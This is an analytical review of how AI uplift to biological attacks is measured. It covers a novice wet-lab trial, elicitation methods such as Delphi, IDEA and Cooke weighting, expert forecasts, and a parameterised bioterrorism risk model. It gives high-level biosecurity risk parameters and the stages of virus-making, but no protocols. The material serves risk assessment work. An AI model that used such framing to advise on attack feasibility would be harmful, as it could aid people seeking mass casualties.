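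For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, without a teacher or written procedure. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers kept them separate and used harmless materials.

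Seventy-seven people could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but firewalls blocked their access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. An independent statistician assigned people to the two groups using a public source of random numbers. Two couriers carried the samples so that the graders could not tell whose samples they were grading.

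The preregistered main outcome was completing all three central tasks, which involved cells, DNA and a virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62), and two more successes in the model group would have made its rate the higher of the two.

The model group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (p = 0.025). These results are suggestive, but the team did not correct for testing several tasks. It also used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and gives p-values about half as large as those from the more common two-sided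 test.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that the true ratio is above 1. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one, although it makes better use of the data.

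The statistical model that produced the figure of 1.42 gives 1.32 for the three-task sequence in the main outcome, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 to account for the three tasks would wrongly suggest that models nearly triple the chance of finishing.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, the share of people who got past the step was higher in the model group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody reaches a later step without passing the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. An analysis that accounts for this gives probabilities of 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. If they did, more of the model group might have finished the tasks in a longer trial.

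### Hands or bad advice

Models that beat virologists on written tests did little for these novices. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing and watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If it is right, better written answers will not help much.

The other explanation is that the models' answers were wrong. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group and got them right about as often. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

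SecureBio and RAND examined the chat transcripts to investigate this. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) concludes that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also finds that 2026 models give more accurate advice. This weakens the trial as evidence about current models, since developers can fix bad advice much faster than novices can learn manual skills. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells without any AI, which counts against the belief that this would be the hard part because it depends so much on touch and sight.

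Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment seems an obvious thing to share. However, heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

### Why the results differ

The trials measured different things with different people, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* rightly warns against comparing their estimates directly.

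| Trial | Task | Participants | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | Written plan | 15 teams | Summer 2023 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI (2024) | Written answers | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | At most mild uplift |
| Anthropic (2025) | Written plan | 8–10 per condition | Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 times |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | Confirmed product: 3 of 5 against 2 of 5 |
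| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Computer tasks | 57 novices | o3, Claude Opus 4 and others | About 5% to 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written plan | 139 novices in biology | Unnamed, pre-release | No material uplift in biology |

The type of task probably explains most of the gap. Claude Opus 4 was available in both the trial with a ratio of 2.53 and the trial with a ratio of 0.79, so a newer model alone does not explain the difference. A plan earns marks for containing the right steps, which language models are good at writing, but success in a laboratory also requires the cells to survive.

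"Novice" covers a wide range. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants came from biological subjects, while the Los Alamos volunteers were laboratory employees from outside biology. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with more training, partly because they thought experts would inflate the measured effect. In a randomised comparison they would not, because the control group would also contain experts. Their sounder reason was that safety frameworks mostly concern people who could not otherwise pose a threat. But people between novices and experts may gain the most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and such people can already handle equipment and spot some wrong answers.

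The result also depends on the baseline. Hong and colleagues had to use firewalls to give the control group an internet without AI, and four of its 76 members still reported using AI occasionally. Outside a trial, an attacker who cannot use the newest model can use last year's. Suppose success is 10 per cent with the internet alone, 18 per cent with last year's model and 20 per cent with this year's. The new model then adds ten percentage points over the internet alone but only two over last year's model. Both figures are correct, and a developer can choose the more flattering one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates the biological risk of Reflection's model as "Limited", partly on the grounds that it adds nothing material beyond comparable open-weight models.

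Participants also differ from attackers in time and motivation. Gupta and colleagues gave people six hours to write a plan. Hong and colleagues gave them about 156 hours in the laboratory but did not let them study at home. Paid volunteers can accept a failure, whereas a determined attacker may try again for years. To allow for this, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of giving up after each failure, the treatment group should have at least 100 people, so that the trial can detect successes that happen about once in 100 tries. Even a group of 100 would often miss them, because if 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 37 per cent chance that all of them fail.

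### "No effect shown" and "no effect"

Hindustan Times reported that AI models "provided no significant uplift" in the 2025 laboratory trial. This is accurate if "significant" means statistically significant, but many readers will take it to mean that the models made no difference worth worrying about, a conclusion the trial cannot support.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Subject experts and superforecasters predicted lower rates, 12 and 27 per cent, but these were still too high. Because only 6.6 per cent of the control group succeeded, the trial lost most of its statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12.3 per cent.

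Someone who gave equal chances to "no effect" and "doubled odds" before the trial should lower the chance of doubled odds from 50 to about 40 per cent on learning only that the result was not significant. Such a result has at least a 95 per cent chance of occurring if there is no effect and a 64 per cent chance if the odds doubled. The exact counts, in which the model group did slightly worse, would lower the chance of doubled odds further, to roughly 30 per cent. The trial is therefore evidence against a large effect, but it is not conclusive.

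To show that a model has no effect, researchers have to say in advance how large an uplift would matter and then show that the whole interval lies below it. If the baseline is 6 per cent and a gain of six percentage points would matter, a trial of a model with no effect needs about 250 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out that gain. By this standard, none of the trials above has shown that a model is harmless. The trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest, with an upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task, which makes a tripling unlikely but a doubling still quite possible.

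### Trials of newer models

No one appears to have published a finished laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The most recent completed evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, whose participants used mid-2025 models and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

This delay is hard to avoid. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every release. They propose running large trials occasionally, finding out exactly where people get stuck, and turning those points into benchmarks that evaluators can run on each new model.

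The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues comes close to this, since it checks newer models' advice on problems that real novices failed to solve. Such a benchmark is more likely to predict uplift than an exam written from scratch. A model that gives the right advice on all of those problems has removed one known obstacle, but how many more novices would then finish depends on the obstacles that come after it, and measuring that requires another trial.

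## Expert elicitation

To convert a result like that of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial into expected deaths per year, analysts must estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how they will fare at the stages that researchers cannot ethically test, and how much harm a successful attack would do. Trials don't provide these estimates, and the historical record helps only a little. If an event has not happened in 50 years, its yearly probability is probably below about 6 per cent, but 50 years without one are nearly as likely at a yearly probability of 0.1 per cent as at 0.01 per cent.

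Assessors fill the gap with judgement, and expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting it, with rules about who answers, in what order, and how the organiser combines the answers. Nuclear engineers have long relied on it. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a 1990 study of five American power plants in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar surveyed experts about attacks with weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones.

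### Delphi rounds

RAND developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Every expert reads the same briefing, then gives a probability and written reasons without consulting the others. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the experts agree and disagree and what the outliers argued. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

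Anonymity in a Delphi study makes it easier for experts to disagree with senior colleagues, and they can learn from each other's written reasons. But agreement in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy. An expert who moves from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent may have learned something or may just want to agree with the group, so organisers should publish the first-round answers as well as the last. Delphi is also slow. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, and a developer may release another model in that time.

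### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a method for combining expert estimates. Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives an estimate. The group then discusses the evidence and clears up ambiguous wording, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines the results mathematically. Unlike in a Delphi study, the experts don't have to reach agreement. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, adopt IDEA for AI risk models. They intend their method for both biological weapons and cyberattacks.

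Every IDEA question has four parts. Suppose the organiser wants the probability that a novice with Model Q completes some laboratory task. An expert might answer as follows:

1. Lowest plausible value: 4 per cent
2. Highest plausible value: 20 per cent
3. Best guess: 10 per cent
4. Confidence that the true value lies between the first two answers: 60 per cent

People asked for a 90 per cent interval tend to make it too narrow. The IDEA protocol reduces this overconfidence by letting experts choose their own interval and then state how confident they are that it contains the true value. The organiser can then rescale all the intervals to the same confidence level. One simple rule for converting a 60 per cent interval to a 90 per cent one is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which turns this expert's interval into 1 to 25 per cent.

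Best guesses can also mislead because experts tend to report the most likely value rather than the average. SaferAI's cybersecurity study fits a probability distribution to each estimated quantity and calculates its mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the number of attempts per year must lie between 1 and 21 and the most likely number is 2, the mean is 5. Multiplying best guesses like this one together would understate the expected harm.

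### Cooke's classical model

Some experts are better at this than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a way to find out which in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). His classical model mixes in "seed questions", whose true answers the organiser knows or will soon learn but the experts do not. For each one, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45 per cent between the 5th and the 50th, 45 per cent between the 50th and the 95th, and 5 per cent above the 95th. An expert's weight, before the organiser scales all the weights to add up to 1, is

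w = C × I if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

I is informativeness, which is higher when the expert's intervals are narrower, and α is a cut-off. C is the calibration score, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected pattern by at least as much through bad luck. With N seed questions, observed shares sᵢ in the four ranges and expected shares pᵢ, it is approximately

C = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)), with three degrees of freedom

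Here are two invented experts who have each answered ten seed questions.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score, C | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness, I | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C × I | 0.83 | 0.0036 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Expert B gave much narrower intervals, and six of the ten true answers fell outside them. These misses lower the calibration score so much that twice the informativeness barely raises Expert B's weight, and a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude Expert B. The penalty is deliberately severe because experts could otherwise gain weight by pretending to know more than they do.

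The method depends on seed questions that resemble the real ones. For biological risk, organisers can ask about the results of laboratory trials, but they have far fewer known answers about how many people will attempt an attack. An expert who is excellent at predicting trial results may be poor at estimating the number of attempts. The weights also do not always change the result much. In a study of rising sea levels that used Cooke's method, Lorenz and Fritz found that the published performance-weighted estimate for 2050 under high warming was close to the equal-weighted one.

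### Combining the estimates

Without seed questions, organisers usually weight every expert equally, but they still have to choose which kind of average to use. Suppose three experts put the yearly probability of an attack at 0.01, 0.1 and 3 per cent. The first row below shows the results of combining these answers in three ways, and each of the other rows shows the results when one expert gives a different answer.

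| Estimates | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 3% | 1.04% | 0.14% | 0.1% |
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 6% | 2.04% | 0.18% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001%, 0.1%, 3% | 1.03% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together, so it averages their orders of magnitude. An organiser could report a risk of about one in 100 or one in 1,000 from the same three answers. The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert's estimate. The geometric mean also depends on the least worried expert's estimate, and is zero if anybody answers zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either estimate is, so it would still be 0.1 per cent if the third expert were certain of an attack.

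The mean is the best-justified way to combine experts' answers when estimating expected deaths. If each expert is equally likely to be right, there is a one-in-three chance that the probability is 3 per cent, and this possibility contributes most of the expected harm. However, a single careless answer can dominate the mean. Publishing every individual answer lets readers check whether this has happened and combine the answers by whichever rule they prefer.

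### A forecast of epidemic risk

The main application of these ideas to AI and biology is a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, summarized in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some capability by early 2026, and with various safeguards in place.

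| Condition | Median expert's yearly estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening by sellers of synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Safeguards lower the forecast from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. Readers of the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* could easily think the fall is from 1.5 per cent, because the abstract gives that figure and the 0.4 per cent without mentioning the scenario in between.

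The 0.3 per cent that the institute calls a baseline is the forecasters' overall expectation for 2028, including whatever AI they thought would exist by then. It is not an estimate of the risk without AI. The overall probability has to be a weighted average of the probabilities with and without the AI capability. A consistent expert who answers 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent with the capability can therefore give AI at most a 20 per cent chance (0.3 / 1.5) of reaching it.

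Most participants wrongly expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. According to TIME's *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*, the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025. By April 2025, SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the virologists. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second capability on its list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

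TIME's headline combines the two findings that experts said the capability would multiply the risk by five and that AI now has the capability. But the experts' forecast was conditional, so it doesn't isolate the risk that the capability itself causes. Someone who expects a result in the 2030s and is asked to imagine it happening by early 2026 will also conclude that AI is advancing much faster than they thought. The 1.5 per cent forecast may therefore include harm from other, stronger abilities that they would then expect by 2028.

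Medians can also exaggerate a change that few people expect. Suppose three experts give overall estimates of 0.1, 0.3 and 2 per cent. When asked about the capability, the first raises their estimate to 1.5 per cent and the others keep theirs. The median rises from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, although two experts think the capability makes no difference. Nothing suggests that the real panel was so lopsided, but the two medians alone are not enough to rule it out. A better summary would be to divide each expert's second estimate by their first and report the median of those ratios.

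### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The forecasts in the institute's next survey could be checked against some actual results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial would complete the three central tasks. The ratios below come from dividing the medians.

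| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least. This is true of the success rates, perhaps because the virologists had forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner. But the virologists' medians were closer to the result on uplift, implying that models would multiply success by 1.3 rather than 2. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

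All 77 panel members also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more. Estimates from the middle half of the panel therefore differed by a factor of up to 200. The 2025 summary shows only 95 per cent confidence intervals around its medians. Those intervals describe how much a median might change with a different sample of experts, and they can be narrow even when the experts disagree widely.

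Parry and colleagues nearly applied Cooke's idea to biology. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges, and selected the best 15: ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. This group's median estimate for the outbreak was 0.18 per cent, not far from the full panel's, but the middle half of its estimates still ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent. People who are good at predicting a laboratory trial can evidently still disagree about how many people will try to cause an epidemic.

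After seeing the trial's results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with models and 5 per cent without. Even with that fivefold uplift, the median was only 0.7 per cent, roughly double the initial estimate. The small increase is reasonable because laboratory skill is one obstacle among several, and because the definition of "human-caused" included accidental releases, which more skilled novices would not necessarily make more common.

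The two surveys' estimates are hard to reconcile. By the time the second panel answered, o3 had met the condition that the first panel associated with a risk of 1.5 per cent, yet the second panel estimated 0.3 per cent. This doesn't prove that the first panel's conditional estimates were too high, because the second panel contained different people and developers had strengthened some safeguards in the meantime. But o3 was also one of the models that the novices in the trial could use, and they did no better than the control group on the main outcome. It looks as though the first panel overestimated what a good score on a written virology test would imply. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the first panel again, which would properly test whether its members change their estimates as they said they would.

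### From a test score to a probability

The first panel had to reason from a test score to an epidemic in one step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to make a smaller inference, in cybersecurity. They showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest task in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the probability that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware.

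The organisers told the experts that the probability without a model was 25 per cent. The experts estimated 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve everything in the benchmark. An assessor can use a curve drawn through such answers to estimate the probability whenever a new model is tested, without convening another panel.

This was a small pilot. Of the twenty experts invited, seven answered every question, with 15 minutes for each task. The organisers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The experts worked in two groups, and Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. This difference is larger than the effect the study set out to measure, since the models of the time supposedly added only 5 to 10 points.

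Giving every expert the 25 per cent figure can also cause anchoring, where people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. An estimate of 30 per cent might reflect a considered view of what the model adds, or only a small adjustment to the figure provided. The organisers could have measured this effect by giving the figure to a random half of the experts and asking the other half to supply their own. However, a shared baseline keeps disagreements about the starting point from obscuring disagreements about AI, and professional forecasters had produced the 25 per cent estimate.

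Nobody appears to have published the same exercise for biology, though it would not be difficult. Experts could estimate the probability that a novice completes one harmless laboratory task using a model with a given score on the Virology Capabilities Test. A later trial could then check their estimates, which would be impossible if they were estimating the probability of an epidemic.

### Language models as simulated experts

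A risk model for one type of attack can require dozens of estimates from each expert. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models. For the model of a ransomware attack on a small company, nine human experts completed two rounds of the IDEA protocol. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert gave as many as 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. For the other models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates in the roles of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

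In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70 per cent. The model multiplies these factors, so the gaps compound. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk due to AI were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

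Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. The humans disagreed most about the same quantities, and a few high estimates pulled their mean above the middle half of the results. One human gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently without considering that value. The simulated experts made a different mistake, sometimes estimating less uplift from a model that could do a harder task, although they had been told that it could do all the easier ones too.

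Lorenz and Fritz tested panels of simulated experts on questions with known answers. The panels had to predict an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark from the scores of other agents. The two leading models they tried were off by an average of only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, but these panels had real data on close comparisons, which a panel on biological attacks would lack. The simulated experts were also overconfident, as their ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

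A more useful finding was that simulated panels can reveal badly worded questions. In a rerun of the ransomware questions, the simulated panels' estimates of the ransom were far below the human estimates. Their briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two figures to get $165,000 per attack, but the question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. An organiser could use a simulated panel to find ambiguous questions before putting them to human experts.

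Five simulated experts played by the same model should not be counted as five independent opinions, because their estimates are nearly identical. After one round of feedback, different characters played by the same model differed by 0.5 percentage points on average, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.4. Different models also tend to give similar estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that models' estimates of that risk had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for AI researchers, and that newer models agreed more closely than older ones. This agreement probably reflects similar training more than knowledge. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the record of a workshop, ranks human specialists as the most valid source of estimates and recommends simulated ones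 only within a structured process.

### Who is on the panel and what they have read

Human experts share sources too. Specialists in AI and biosecurity read the same few trials and go to the same workshops, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If n experts' errors have an average correlation of r, their mean is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With 46 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. The true correlation is unknown, but a large panel can be much less informative than the same number of independent experts. Recruiting more people from the same circle would add little, but a few outsiders, such as police investigators or historians of terrorism, might add a lot.

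Recruitment can also bias the results. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of its experts from leading molecular biology laboratories and others from AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks. People who choose to work on a threat may do so because they already think it is serious. Experts also select themselves by agreeing to take part, and in the ransomware study only nine of the 43 experts approached agreed.

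Superforecasters do not share that bias, and in a 2022 tournament they generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than the specialists did, as Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* In the 2025 study, the two groups' estimates were close. But superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolved within months or a few years, and that record is little evidence of their skill at forecasting events that happen less than once a century. Organisers should at least report the groups separately, because a pooled median depends on how many of each they invited.

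Some of the most relevant evidence is classified. Intelligence agencies may know of plots that failed early or of groups that looked for scientists and found none. This information could raise or lower estimates of the number of attempts, which is the quantity outside experts are worst placed to estimate. A government could put a public panel's questions to a second panel whose members have security clearance, and publish only the distribution of the second panel's answers. If the cleared panel's median were ten times higher or lower than the public one, outsiders would learn something important without seeing the evidence. Adding a few officials to an ordinary panel would not work, because Delphi and IDEA both rely on experts explaining their reasons, and these officials could not explain theirs.

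## Models that turn uplift into a probability of harm

The first panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed had to estimate the risk of an epidemic from a test score in a single judgement. A risk model breaks that judgement into parts. The modeller lists everything that has to happen before anyone dies, estimates each item separately and multiplies the estimates. A reader who disagrees with one number can then change it and see how the result changes. Peppin and colleagues (2024), who doubt much of the published evidence on AI and biological risk, have called for this kind of whole-chain risk analysis because a test of an AI model covers only one step in the chain.

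*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models one scenario, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. "Lone" includes groups of up to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

### Six parameters

Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, multiplies six parameters:

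expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

The first four differ between three groups of people, so Righetti works them out for each group and adds the results. "Biology PhDs" have a doctorate that involved laboratory work, "science graduates" have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and "others" have neither. Where a cell below has three values, they follow that order. The evidence ratings are Righetti's own.

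| Parameter | Meaning | Evidence | Without the AI capability | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, actors | People who could afford the attempt | High | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Unchanged |
| L, laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Low | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| O, operational success | Share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | Medium | 67% / 33% / 33% | Unchanged |
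| R, intent | Attempts per million people per year | Low | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| E, escalation | Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Low | 20% | Unchanged |
| D, deaths | Average toll if it does | High | 2.5 million | Unchanged |

The number of actors is the easiest to estimate. Righetti started from American degree statistics, discounted older graduates whose skills may have faded, removed people without enough money, and scaled the result up to the world. Nobody has caused an epidemic on purpose, but Righetti rates the evidence on deaths as high because records of natural epidemics go back to 1600.

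Laboratory success is much harder. In an earlier exercise, twelve experts gave novices a 0 to 5 per cent chance of succeeding and highly skilled individuals a 55 to 75 per cent chance. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents implied about 1 per cent for science graduates and 11 per cent for biology PhDs. Righetti also calculated estimates from error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, and got 0.02 per cent and 13 per cent, but settled on 1 per cent and 20 per cent.

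These figures depend on how soon people give up. Righetti estimates that of those who try for a month, 32 per cent would continue for three months, 16 per cent for six and 8 per cent for a year. Based on the survey's medians, the few people who would keep trying for at least a year account for 63 per cent of the expected successes among science graduates. An AI system would therefore have to help people succeed quickly to make a large difference.

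Righetti used other crimes to estimate lower and upper bounds for operational success. Two of 32 known plots to kill an American president since the Second World War injured their target, which suggests a floor of 6 per cent, and 18 of 23 large heists succeeded, which suggests a ceiling of 78 per cent. For intent, past cases in which someone might have chosen an epidemic weapon suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, and the rate of presidential plots suggests about 0.1. The table's 0.03 for science graduates lies between them.

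The last column of the table assumes a future AI system that passes two tests. In a three-month randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make the virus by ten percentage points. It also helps graduates write an attack plan that judges chosen by the US national security community score at 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in an earlier RAND study. Hong and colleagues observed no gain on their main outcome with mid-2025 models, which is far short of the first test.

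Righetti reports that the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent (90 per cent credible interval 0.02 to 1.4) to about 1.0 per cent (0.15 to 13). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely want to try.

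GovAI's web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and about 10,000 deaths a year. Its percentages match the median estimates of the people who reviewed the model, so "the GovAI estimate" could refer to either set of figures.

### Checking the sums

A reader can reproduce the totals from the table. For biology PhDs without the AI capability, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3 per million gives 0.0060 successful releases a year. Science graduates add 0.0020 and others 0.0007, for a total of 0.0087. Multiplying by the 20 per cent chance of escalation gives a yearly probability of 0.17 per cent. The same calculation with the AI capability gives 1.4 per cent.

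These figures are slightly higher than the published medians. One possible reason is that Righetti multiplied three component probabilities to get an escalation figure of 16 per cent, then rounded it to 20. Using 16 per cent gives totals of 0.14 and 1.1 per cent, very close to the published medians, although this could be a coincidence.

The published summary table also mislabels the operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". If that were right, two thirds of biology PhDs would fail at this stage, but only a third of everyone else. The text defines the parameter as the share who succeed, and a more detailed table labels it a success rate. The total with the AI capability confirms this definition, since it would be 2.4 per cent if the summary table's label were right, more than twice the published median. The baseline probability is 0.17 per cent on either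 reading.

The value for science graduates and others also varies within the report, from 33 per cent in one table to 26 per cent in others and 50 per cent in the text. The first two are probably the mean and median of the same distribution, which runs from 10 to 70 per cent. None of this changes the conclusion much, but it shows a benefit of publishing the working, since readers could not have found a reversed label if the report had given only a rating of "moderate".

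### How much of the rise a trial would show

The trial Righetti describes tests science graduates in a laboratory. In the AI column, laboratory success also rises for the other two groups, and intent doubles for everyone except biology PhDs. Making these changes one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
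| Laboratory success of science graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Laboratory success of biology PhDs rises from 20% to 40% | 0.69% |
| Laboratory success of others rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.81% |
| Intent doubles for science graduates and others | 1.38% |

Only the first change comes straight from the trial, and it accounts for a third of the total rise. The doubling of intent accounts for nearly half, but no capability test measures intent, and the factor of two is a guess. Righetti argues, plausibly, that more people will try something if they know it is likely to work, and warns that leaving out such effects could lead to a serious underestimate. Still, a developer whose model passed both tests would have evidence for a figure closer to 0.6 or 0.8 per cent than to 1.4 per cent.

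The order of the rows also affects how much each one adds. Doubling intent adds 0.57 percentage points at the bottom of the table because the earlier rows have already made many more people capable. Without any gain in capability, it would add only 0.05. Righetti found the same effect with larger changes. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only the laboratory success rate of science graduates was raised, even to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 when only their intent was raised, to one per million. Raising both pushed the figure above 100,000.

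The main rate of intent may be too high. In an appendix, the report estimates that one person in a billion would make a serious attempt in a given year, which is one-thirtieth of the table's figure for science graduates. The appendix may be left over from an earlier draft. If science graduates and others both had the lower rate, and it still doubled, the probabilities would be 0.12 per cent without the AI capability and 0.30 per cent with it. AI would then multiply the risk by about 2.4 rather than 8.

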